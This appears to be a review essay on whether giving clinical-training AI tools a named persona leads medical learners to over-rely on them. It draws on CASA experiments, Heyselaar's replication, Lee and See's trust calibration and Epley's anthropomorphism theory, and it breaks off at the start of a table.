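# Do AI personas lead clinical learners to trust a training tool more than its reliability warrants? What the Computers-Are-Social-Actors research predicts

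## When does trust in a clinical training tool exceed its reliability?

A medical school can present the same language model to its students either as "Dr Marsh, consultant rheumatologist", with a portrait and a friendly opening line, or as a text box labelled "assistant". The model, its medical instructions and its answers are identical, so both versions are right and wrong on the same questions. If students believe Dr Marsh more readily than the text box, the difference comes from something other than the quality of the answers.

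Dr Marsh is a persona, an AI system presented as a particular character with a name and often a face, voice, job title or personality. The text box is the neutral agent, the same system with the same content but no human attributes. Two theories give reasons to expect people to respond to them differently. Under the Computers-Are-Social-Actors (CASA) paradigm, people apply social rules to computers that show social cues, even though they know the computers are not people. The psychologist Nicholas Epley's three-factor theory describes when people attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. Neither theory addresses accuracy, but whether people trust a tool too much depends partly on how accurate it is. Judging whether trust is excessive therefore requires a standard, which depends on the job the software does.

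### Patient, tutor, examiner

Software in clinical education simulates patients for students to interview, teaches or suggests diagnoses, and marks performance. In *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education*, Ismail and Zafira (2026) reviewed 17 studies of learners in the health professions. The uses of AI included virtual patients, automated feedback and mock examinations, and the concerns included over-reliance.

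An AI standardized patient takes a role traditionally played by trained actors, so its reliability is how faithfully it simulates a real patient. Studies have measured this in different ways, with mixed results. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient built from hospital records, and 94.15% of its answers were correct when checked against those records. Twenty medical students then interviewed both the software and human volunteers by text, without knowing which was which, and rated the software's emotions as more believable (4.37 against 3.74 on a five-point scale). In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 92 students spoke aloud with a patient they knew was software. Those who answered the survey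 rated its realism, compared with a human actor's, at 1.8 out of 5. The two systems differ in too many ways to say why the ratings differed.

Comparisons with human dialogue find subtler faults. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, fed ten models the clinicians' lines from 21 recorded interviews with human simulated patients. No model came closest to the humans on every measure. The humans used about 13 words a turn, while one model used almost 90. Every model produced fewer "ums" and other interjections than the humans did. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation*, a 2026 paper on training psychiatrists, identifies oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems. Oversharing matters because a student who hears the whole history after one question has not practised taking a history.

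Variety is harder to judge because it can't be seen in a single conversation. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers of 17 models playing psychiatric patients with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a standard depression questionnaire, at moderately severe to severe totals, they reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47–62% for real respondents. Each transcript can look plausible, yet a trainee who took a dozen such patients as a fair sample would conclude that depressed people have all eight symptoms.

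An AI that plays a patient needs a name and a manner as part of the exercise. The comparison between persona and neutral agent therefore matters most for tutors and examiners, where a name is optional.

For a tutor or diagnostic aid, reliability means factual accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?* tested master's students and three AI tools on 53 multiple-choice questions about multiple sclerosis. The students averaged 82.2%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 81.1%, and "Prof. Valmed", a tool with an academic title in its name, scored 91.3% on the questions it answered. It left seven unanswered, so it got 42 of the full 53 right, or 79%. The differences between the tools were not statistically significant. It is fine for a tutor to decline to answer, but comparing its accuracy with users' trust requires specifying whether unanswered questions count.

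A tool's average accuracy can also hide cases where it does badly. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students three written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4o through its ordinary interface, with no persona. On its own, the model gave the right diagnosis 71.6% of the time overall, but only 17.6% of the time for a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. In her case it mostly suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood form of the disease. Of the 34 students with access to the model, one chose that diagnosis at first, and 13 gave it as their final answer. Two others asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

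An AI examiner has no answer key to be checked against, so its reliability means agreement with expert raters. The usual setting is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students work through simulated encounters while an examiner scores them against a checklist. In the Beijing study with the voice patient, Gao and colleagues had a second model score each interview and compared its marks with those of ten teachers. The intraclass correlation, where 1 would mean identical scores, was 0.51 overall, 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. Some of that disagreement came from the teachers, whose differences in strictness accounted for 37% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their total scores. Human marking can be much more consistent. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* found agreement of 0.90 to 0.92 between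 human graders on short written answers.

A tool's reliability also depends on the information it receives. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave higher marks than physicians did for physical examination, but the physicians had watched video and the model had only transcripts and written notes. An "examiner" with a clinical title may therefore praise a student's examination technique without any means of observing it. Consistent scores can also be wrong, so Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability and agreement with experts separately in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*.

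One product may do several of these jobs. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model with two sets of instructions. One set makes it play the patient, and the other makes it a tutor that gives hints, acts as the OSCE examiner and calculates the score. *MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar training system, points out that a plausible patient does not show that the feedback afterwards is complete or clinically appropriate. It argues that trust in the encounter and trust in the evaluation are connected but may develop differently.

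### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for this question comes largely from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as a student writing down the diagnosis that the tutor suggested. Reliability is how often the tool's output is correct on the task in question.

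Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it, but they act on that intention only if time, workload and the effort of using the machine allow. A student who thinks highly of Dr Marsh may still look up the answer because an exam is near, while one who thinks little of her may copy her answer because it is late. Operators who doubted their own skill relied more on automatic controllers, so beginners might be expected to rely on a tutor even at moderate levels of trust. But in one comparison that Lee and See report, students were more confident in themselves than pilots were and delegated less to the automation, so inexperience alone does not predict how much a learner will rely on a tutor.

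Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted an automated navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost part of their benefit. Over-reliance, the behavioural counterpart of overtrust, means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

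Trust needs more than calibration on average, and Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when the tool's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to the particular part or moment that deserves it. The rheumatology trial illustrates lost resolution, although it measured students' confidence in their own diagnoses, not their trust in the model. Confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after students used GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose, so on average they did not become overconfident and, if anything, ended slightly underconfident. But before they consulted the model, their more confident diagnoses were more often right, and afterwards confidence had no detectable relation to correctness.

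A persona could plausibly make learners' trust less specific to each part of a tool. In the industrial studies, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. If the same name and face present the hints, the diagnoses and the marks, learners might find it harder to judge each separately. That is conjecture, but Lee and See document that surface features can shift trust without any link to capability. In one study they cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and they ask for careful evaluation of any humanlike presentation.

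### Why a higher trust score does not show inflation

Suppose learners rate their trust in the neutral agent at 4.8 out of 7 and in the persona at 5.5 (both figures are invented). Since the two gave identical answers, the presentation caused the rise. The rise is not necessarily excessive, though. Learners may have trusted the neutral agent too little, in which case the persona brought their trust closer to the level the tool's reliability warrants. Relying too little on a tool can also lead to errors. In the rheumatology trial, Roemer and colleagues counted 8 instances out of 73 in which a student rejected the model's correct diagnosis and ended up wrong.

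Users may also have trusted the neutral agent more than its reliability warranted. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of errors in medical language models, notes that their output is often fluent enough for users to accept it uncritically when they lack the expertise or time to check. The neutral score is a baseline for the persona's effect and should not be treated as the correct amount of trust. A questionnaire cannot show the correct amount, because nobody knows which point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a tool that is right 80% of the time.

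Learners' responses to wrong answers are more informative than their trust ratings because they show over-reliance directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters staged the suggestions and chose the error rate, so these figures do not transfer to a clinic.

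Roemer and colleagues report an over-reliance ratio of 8 out of 29, where 29 is the number of instances in which the model was wrong. But 13 students ended on the wrong diagnosis in the arthritis case alone, so the ratio evidently counts something narrower than ending on the model's wrong answer, and it cannot serve as an acceptance rate. A study of personas needs to measure how often learners accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and how often the tool is right.

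### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how those three rates combine. A tutor answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. With the neutral agent, learners accept 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With the persona, they accept 95% and 60%. The example also assumes that learners who reject a wrong answer find the right one, and that learners who reject a right answer get the question wrong.

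With the neutral agent, learners accept 72 of the 80 correct answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for a final score of 84. With the persona, they accept 76 correct answers and reject 8 wrong ones, which also gives 84. Over-reliance rises from 8 accepted errors to 12, but a study that measured only final accuracy would not detect the increase.

If the same tutor faces harder questions and gets only 60 right, while learners' habits stay the same, the neutral agent's learners get 54 + 24 = 78 right and the persona's get 57 + 16 = 73.

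| Tutor's correct answers (of 100) | Errors accepted, neutral | Errors accepted, persona | Final score, neutral | Final score, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 24 | 78 | 73 |
| 70 | 12 | 18 | 81 | 78.5 |
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 84 | 84 |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 87 | 89.5 |

If *r* is the tutor's reliability as a fraction, final accuracy is 0.90*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) = 0.60 + 0.30*r* with the neutral agent and 0.95*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*) = 0.40 + 0.55*r* with the persona. The two are equal when 0.20 = 0.25*r*, that is, at *r* = 0.80. With the persona, learners reject 5 fewer of every 100 correct answers from the tutor, but they also catch 20 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. The persona therefore improves final accuracy only if the tutor gives more than four right answers for each wrong one.

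The 80% comes from the invented rates and is not a threshold for real tools. With real tools, too, the same shift in behaviour can help or harm depending on reliability, and the shift has two parts. In the example, learners became more willing to accept both good and bad answers, and they also got worse at telling them apart, with the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinking from 50 points to 35. Signal detection measures can separate these two changes.

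Within one course, real tools can be above the break-even point on some questions and below it on others. *When AI models take the exam* reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored 9.04 on a respiratory medicine exam on which students averaged 5.78. On such questions, a persona that made students more accepting would probably raise their scores. On the arthritis case, where GPT-4o was right 17.6% of the time, the invented acceptance rates would give final accuracies of about 65% with the neutral agent and 50% with the persona. Students do not know in advance whether a question is one the tool answers well.

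The example assumes that learners always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, which is optimistic. In the rheumatology trial, students using search engines without a language model found the right diagnosis 32.4% of the time. If learners recover only one time in three, the break-even point in the example drops from 80% to about 57%, because most of the wrong answers the persona leads them to accept are on questions they would have got wrong anyway. On this measure, the persona looks safest with the weakest students.

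This result is odd for a training tool, and it arises because the final answer is scored while the tutor is still available. A student who accepts a wrong suggestion leaves the session believing the diagnosis as if a consultant had confirmed it, whereas one who rejects it without finding the right answer at least knows that the question is open. Roemer and colleagues list "mis-skilling" among the risks of training with language models. The number of accepted errors, 8 versus 12 in the first version of the example, does not depend on how well learners recover after rejecting a wrong suggestion.

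## What did the experiments on social responses to computers show, and do they replicate?

A persona can lead learners to accept more of a tool's errors only if they treat a name and manner as reasons to go along with the tool. The oldest experimental evidence that they might comes from Stanford University in the 1990s, where Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their students studied whether people apply everyday social manners and prejudices to machines. The paper researchers usually cite for this work, known as CASA, is *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1994 conference paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber.

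Two years later, in *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued more broadly that "media equal real life", meaning that people respond to computers, television and film as they respond to actual people and places, automatically and even when they think it unreasonable. They counted 35 studies in support, some of which did not involve conversation. For instance, pictures that seemed to move towards the viewer stimulated the brain as if real objects were approaching.

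CASA is the narrower part of this claim, about computers and similar devices. According to Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, it applies only when a machine shows enough social cues and the user sees the machine as the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. They set no threshold because the number of cues needed varies with the person and the situation, though they do exclude a stapler with googly eyes.

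### Crossing out the person

Reeves and Nass describe their method as a recipe. The researcher finds an experiment on how people treat one another, then replaces a person with a computer in both the rule it supports and the procedure, so that a human tutor becomes a computer tutor. The researcher runs the new experiment with the original measures and statistics and checks whether the result matches. For example, if people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved, they should also like computers that praise them.

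This commits the researcher to a prediction before collecting any data, and psychologists have already shown that the procedure can detect the effect between humans. But it assumes that the task measures the same thing when the partner is a machine. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) questioned whether this holds for a standard test of consideration. A player picks one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that someone else will choose from the remaining two. Picking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other player both colours. Earlier studies found no consideration towards robots in this test. That could mean that people are inconsiderate to robots, or that they assume robots don't want pens. When Nientimp and colleagues used objects that people had judged equally relevant to humans and robots, considerate choices were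 more common than in the earlier studies.

*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), an early talk abstract from the Stanford group, reported that experienced users judging a computer's performance followed the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that users also treated different voices as distinct agents. That finding is relevant to the earlier conjecture that using a single face for hints, diagnoses and marks makes them harder to judge separately, although the experiment did not test it.

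### The politeness experiment

When the mayor of New York asks people "How am I doing?", they answer more kindly than they would to a newspaper's pollster. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would also rate a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later followed the original scripts and described the procedure in detail.

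1. In the tutoring stage, the screen showed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each one, participants marked how much they already knew about it. They believed that the computer used these answers to choose the next fact, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
2. The computer then set a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. Participants believed that each question had an objectively correct answer, which was untrue.
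3. In the scoring stage, the computer told every participant that they had got the same 8 questions right. It also commented on its own teaching, saying that it had supplied very useful facts and performed extremely well.
4. Finally, participants rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Some answered on the computer that had just taught them, and others on an identical computer elsewhere in the laboratory.

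In the first version Reeves and Nass describe, with 22 people, those who evaluated the teaching computer on that computer itself gave higher ratings than the others on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if they were all being polite. In a second version, people who answered on paper gave less favourable and more varied ratings than those who answered on the teaching computer. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) gave the fullest account, with 30 participants using text and 30 using voice, each group split between answering on the same computer, a different one and paper. Politeness appeared with both text and voice. According to Reeves and Nass, voices made the interaction no more social than text did.

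The experimenters had removed almost everything that would now count as a persona. The computer had no name and showed no face or character on screen, and the text version had no voice. It called itself "this computer", never "I", addressed the participant as "you" and used no language that suggested feelings. It still used text, took turns with the participant and acted as a tutor, and Reeves and Nass argued that this was enough to prompt social responses. In their view, people treat a thing as human when in doubt, which Reeves and Nass call the conservative error.

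This experiment does not quite show that users think better of a machine they treat socially, though people often cite it in the CASA literature as evidence of that. The researchers themselves thought that people who answered on the same computer were being less honest, so the difference was in what they were willing to say. A student who is polite to Dr Marsh may still doubt her diagnosis. The finding is more troubling for anyone who measures trust by questionnaire, because if the persona itself asks the questions, politeness could raise its score without any change in belief. Reeves and Nass drew a similar conclusion for product testing and recommended collecting opinions on paper or on another computer.

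The experiment was also very small. Heyselaar gives mean ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, with 10 people in each group. The reported *t* of 3.5 implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect on politeness. With 10 people per group, a gap has to exceed about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect is modest, any significant estimate from an experiment of that size will therefore overstate it.

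### Voices, flattery, teams and televisions

Other experiments tested social rules that bear more directly on how competent a machine seems. In one published by Nass, Moon and Green in 1997 and summarised by Gambino and colleagues, participants rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. An irrelevant human attribute changed what people thought the machine knew, and the effect depended on the topic. This is among the Stanford results closest to a designer's choice of a name and portrait for a tutor. In another 1997 experiment, Fogg and Nass found that people preferred computers that flattered them to computers that did not.

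Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, gave computers dominant or submissive personalities by changing only how they phrased the same information. From a study of 48 participants, they concluded that people prefer computers whose personality resembles their own, just as they tend to prefer similar people. The same computer personality may therefore appeal to some learners and put off others, and a class average could hide both reactions.

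The experiment on teams came closest to measuring reliance. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank items by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking, exchanged comments with the computer about every item, and ranked the items again. The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and told the others that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated on their own work alone.

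Sharing an evaluation with the computer affected everything the researchers measured. Students who shared one felt more like part of a team, rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The difference in that last measure was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the reported statistics. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure. Nass and colleagues thought a label might work only when it makes people feel they share an outcome, and they noted that their label was stronger than many that had worked between humans.

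Later summaries have blurred this result. Gambino and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that people rated a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate, but the label was the part of the experiment that did not produce this effect. This matters for clinical training because a persona is partly a label. A student preparing for an exam already depends on the tutor's answers being good, whether the tutor is presented as Dr Marsh or as a plain text box.

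Specialist labels did have an effect. Nass reported in the 1992 abstract that people judged content to be better, and more uniform, on a television that showed only one kind of programme than on one that showed several. The "specialist" television is the closest parallel in this literature to the title "consultant rheumatologist". The comparison is loose, since nobody in the television study was asking for advice or acting on it, but it suggests that titles implying expertise may have more effect than titles implying companionship.

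### Habit without belief

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) gives the standard explanation of why people are polite to a computer they know has no feelings. People learn social rules so thoroughly that a few cues trigger them, and they then apply the rules without asking whether they suit a computer. Nass and Moon, as quoted by Gambino and colleagues, describe users as "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer". They treat politeness as an overlearned habit and the television result as a "premature cognitive commitment", in which people accept a label when they first meet it and do not examine it again.

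The idea of mindlessness came from the psychologist Ellen Langer. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reported three field experiments on whether people attend to the meaning of a request or only to its familiar form. In the best known, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. An empty reason (needing to make copies) worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small, but did not help when it was larger, presumably because the greater inconvenience made people think. If the same holds for computers, habit should influence small courtesies more than decisions with serious consequences, and a student may treat accepting a diagnosis as either.

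Reeves and Nass considered several rival explanations of the politeness result.

- **The participants were naive.** They had chosen daily computer users, many of whom wrote programs, because such people were the least likely to believe that machines have feelings.
- **The participants guessed the purpose and obliged.** Nobody who was asked guessed that the study concerned politeness or that the number of computers mattered. They thought it was about learning with computers.
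- **The participants were playing along.** Nobody reported pretending that the computer was a person.
- **The participants were being polite to the programmer.** Nobody said that they had thought about the programmer. People who used two computers also assumed that one programmer had written the software for both, so courtesy towards the programmer should have raised the ratings on either machine.

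Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people respond socially to computers because they have the programmer in mind. Everyone had an identical interaction, but some participants were told they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people always have the programmer in mind, the two groups should respond the same way. Their responses differed, and responses also differed in a second study that replaced the programmer with a person on a network. Both experiments are good evidence against the programmer explanation, but they do not show that the response to the computer was mindless.

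The evidence for mindlessness is weaker, since much of it consists of participants' denials. When Reeves and Nass told participants their prediction, all of them said they would never change a rating to be polite to a computer, and the researchers concluded that the politeness was unconscious. But participants would also have denied being polite if something else had lowered the ratings on the second computer. The paper questionnaire rules out some of these other causes, but people may answer differently on paper. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes an attempt to separate mindless from thoughtful processing, using technologies from books to smart speakers. Mindless processing explained people's social responses better, but the two patterns of response were highly correlated, so it is hard to say how well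 the study separated them.

Nass and Moon also reject anthropomorphism as an explanation, although Nass had used the word for the findings in 1992. By 1996 he and his co-authors described anthropomorphism as brief, conscious and idiosyncratic, like shouting at a car, whereas the responses in the teammate experiment lasted about 50 minutes and participants were unaware of them. Under CASA, then, a learner can defer to Dr Marsh without attributing any human qualities to her. Epley's theory, by contrast, is about those attributions.

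### The 2023 replication

For nearly thirty years nobody repeated the politeness experiment directly. The theory gave little reason to, since it predicted that people's responses would not change much in that time. Reeves and Nass thought the human brain had evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, and brains do not evolve noticeably in a generation. They also reported the same responses in children, students, business people and technology experts, which suggested that experience with computers would not weaken them.

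Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, averaging 22.7 years old, recruited through a Dutch university. The computers again said "this computer" and praised their own teaching. Seventy-four participants rated the tutor on the same machine, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. The mean rating was 5.7 in both groups. The spread of answers did not differ reliably either (2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other, whereas the original found 2.0 and 2.5).

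The sample was large enough to make the null result informative. Heyselaar planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, less than a third of the original estimate. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations. This excludes an effect close to the original estimate, but not a small courtesy effect of, say, 0.2 standard deviations.

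Heyselaar raises an objection to this reading. People now expect devices to share data, so participants may have thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The ratings slightly support this. Both groups in 2022 gave almost the same rating as the polite group in the original (5.7 against 5.6), well above the supposedly honest 4.5. If the politeness had simply disappeared, their ratings might have been closer to 4.5. But students in different countries and decades may use a rating scale differently, so the comparison is weak evidence. A paper questionnaire would have helped, because participants wouldn't expect the first computer to see their answers on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for unrelated reasons.

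The replication was also limited because it used modern machines, since the original model was unavailable, and tested only politeness. It leaves open whether people still stereotype a computer by its voice or rate a specialist device more highly.

Heyselaar also reverses one of the theory's claims. Reeves and Nass wrote that treating media as mere tools takes effort, and that people tend not to manage it when they are tired or busy. Heyselaar quotes the passage as though it described anthropomorphic responses. The theory as Reeves and Nass meant it predicts the strongest social responses in people with little attention to spare. A student using a tutor after a night shift may have much less attention to spare than a participant alone in a quiet cubicle. That difference cannot explain why the result changed, because the original participants also sat in a laboratory, but it is a reason not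 to assume that the null result extends to a ward.

### Novelty, generation or new habits

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The original participants knew e-mail and word processing, but few had used a computer that taught them anything or commented on its own work. On this account, people stopped responding socially to such behaviour once it became ordinary. This undercuts the argument that the early participants were too experienced with computers to be naive, because they had little experience with social ones.

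Heyselaar finds the same pattern in other studies: social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This classification looks convenient, however, because it requires text chatbots to have lost their novelty by 2003 and robots to have lost theirs between 2016 and 2021. Nobody in these comparisons measured how novel the technology seemed to the participants. Smartphones are also awkward for the theory. Gambino and colleagues list a 2018 study of politeness to phones among the results that support CASA, and they report that 81% of American adults owned a smartphone a year later.

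Some early attempts to replicate the effects failed. In a University of Saskatchewan thesis, Chiasson (2004) tested praise, team formation and politeness with children and found little evidence of the predicted effects, although Reeves and Nass had included children among the groups who respond socially. This result fits the novelty account reasonably well, because children who have used computers all their lives might respond less if familiarity matters. It would also fit if the original effects had been overestimated.

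A preprint on age supports the familiarity explanation more directly. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults still do, particularly those between 43 and 51. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity and to desensitisation to social cues from computers. The older band includes the generation the Stanford group studied, since an undergraduate aged 20 in 1994 turned 50 in 2024. If habits formed in youth persist, the original finding may have been right for its participants but not for people born later. The age pattern is some evidence for this explanation, which is more generous to the 1990s work than the suspicion that groups of ten people exaggerated the effect.

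Most students in a first medical or nursing degree fall in the group that showed no effect, while many practising clinicians on refresher courses fall in the group that showed one. If this difference holds up, a persona tested on undergraduates could affect their supervisors differently.

Gambino and colleagues offer a third account, in which people still respond by habit but have learned new habits. They describe these habits as "scripts", a psychological term for stored sequences of expected behaviour, like the one people follow when ordering a drink at a bar. On this account, users in the 1990s had scripts only for dealing with humans, so they applied those to computers. After years of using search boxes, voice assistants and chatbots, people now have scripts for dealing with "media agents" and apply them just as automatically. Gambino and colleagues also consider a simpler possibility,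 that participants in the contrary studies noticed they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one.

The script account explains the replication well, since a person who knows that software has no feelings to hurt has no reason to be polite to it. It also explains why responses shift as people get used to a device. Gambino and colleagues cite one study in which trust in a smartphone agent developed over two months, and another in which children's social responses to a robot declined. But the account would fit a shift in either direction. The original CASA paradigm predicted that people would follow the rules they use with humans, which psychologists had already written down. Until someone describes the script for media agents, the revised account cannot predict whether a learner will defer to a chatbot's diagnosis or be suspicious of it. Gambino and colleagues accept that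 finding out will take exploratory work, which CASA experiments are not suited to.

### What carries over to fluent chatbots

The failed desktop experiment used a black-and-white screen that displayed the words "this computer", which is very different from a language model that converses in the first person. If enough cues still produce social responses, chatbots have many such cues, so that experiment does not settle whether people respond socially to them. Tests on chatbots are more relevant, and they suggest that the effects persist but are smaller. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-repeat of a 2019 study on "conversational human voice", a writing style that makes a chatbot sound more like a person. The style still increased social presence, the sense of being with someone, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. The effects were generally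 smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

The competence result is the one that matters for a tutor, because a learner might enjoy Dr Marsh's company without thinking her any more likely to be right. Nientimp and colleagues found a similar separation with a physical robot. Thirty-two people kept a small robot called Cozmo at home and played with it for at least 20 minutes a day over three days. By the end they saw it as more humanlike, but they were no more considerate towards it in the object-choosing test. Nientimp and colleagues see this as support for the growing criticism of CASA, though the doubts about whether robots want pens apply here too.

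People also don't respond to machines exactly as they do to humans. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people behaved more socially in a text conversation when they believed their partner was human. On the present evidence, a weaker version of CASA is much easier to defend than the claim that media equal real life. In this version, people treat computers partly as they treat one another, to a degree that depends on the cues, the user's age and the task.

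Even if the original claim were true, it would fit poorly with a persona effect. Reeves and Nass held that people need very little encouragement to respond socially, and they found that adding a voice to plain text made no difference. A neutral chatbot already has language, turn-taking and a tutor's role. If those are sufficient, learners will respond socially to it too, and a name and portrait may add little. The gender and television experiments point the other way, because in them a particular cue changed a particular judgement. Neither the politeness experiment nor its replication can settle this, because neither compared a named machine with an unnamed one.

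None of the classic experiments compared trust with accuracy. In the politeness study, the tutor prepared participants for a test that had no real answers and gave everyone the same invented score, so there was no real competence to compare their ratings with. The gender experiment showed that a voice can change how expert a machine seems, which is part of what inflated trust requires, but it did not show whether anyone then accepted bad advice.

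The teammate experiment recorded behaviour, and its index of openness to influence included a question about trust in the computer's information. But the computer had no independent knowledge of deserts. It generated its ranking from the student's own by a fixed rule, so the item a student ranked second, for example, was fifth on the computer's list. This kept the amount of disagreement the same for everyone, which was sensible for a study of conformity. It also means that the students who moved their rankings furthest towards the computer's were following advice whose quality nobody had set or measured.

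## When do people see software as humanlike, according to Epley's theory?

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo try to explain why people sometimes, but not always, anthropomorphize things, meaning that they attribute motivations, intentions or emotions to them. Epley's example, in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, is a driver who usually starts the car and presses the pedal but sometimes pets the dashboard and pleads with it.

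### Starting from the human case

According to Epley's theory, people see a mind in a machine when they use what they know well to guess about something unfamiliar. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review concerned with children and voice assistants, distinguishes between guesses based on people's knowledge of their own inner experience and guesses based on their knowledge of humans in general. People use both kinds of knowledge by default because they come to mind easily, and correct the guess as they acquire other knowledge about the agent and apply it. Young children show this default most clearly because they learn about people before they learn much biology. They reason about animals as if animals were people, and do so less as they gain experience of animals or absorb what their culture knows about them.

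One factor in Epley's theory is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge that an agent brings to mind. A face, a voice or humanlike movement raises anthropomorphism by making people think of humans. Knowing how the agent works lowers it, but only if the person remembers that knowledge at the time and uses it.

A humanlike design is therefore different from what people infer from it. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) complain that researchers often use one word for both. They imagine a robot with eyes that moves away when someone approaches. One person might conclude that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A robot designer might conclude neither, knowing that the eyes are there to make people comfortable. Similarly, a designer can give "Dr Marsh" her name and portrait, but whether she seems to have intentions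 depends partly on the student.

### Unpredictable machines

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. This wish grows stronger when a machine behaves unexpectedly, or when something depends on predicting what it will do next, and people become more inclined to explain its behaviour by what it "wants". They have less need to do so when the machine behaves as expected or they can control it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes an experiment with moving marbles. People who controlled the magnet that moved them rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people without control did so more often.

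Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this factor in five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. The first was a survey. Among 49 undergraduates, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second sample of 63, malfunctions correlated with apparent "beliefs and desires" at 0.34. People with faulty computers may differ from others in many ways, so the other four studies were experiments. In each, participants rated how much a device had a mind, and in most they also rated whether it had intentions, consciousness or emotions.

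| What the researchers varied | People | Mean rating, unpredictable or motivated | Mean rating, comparison | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
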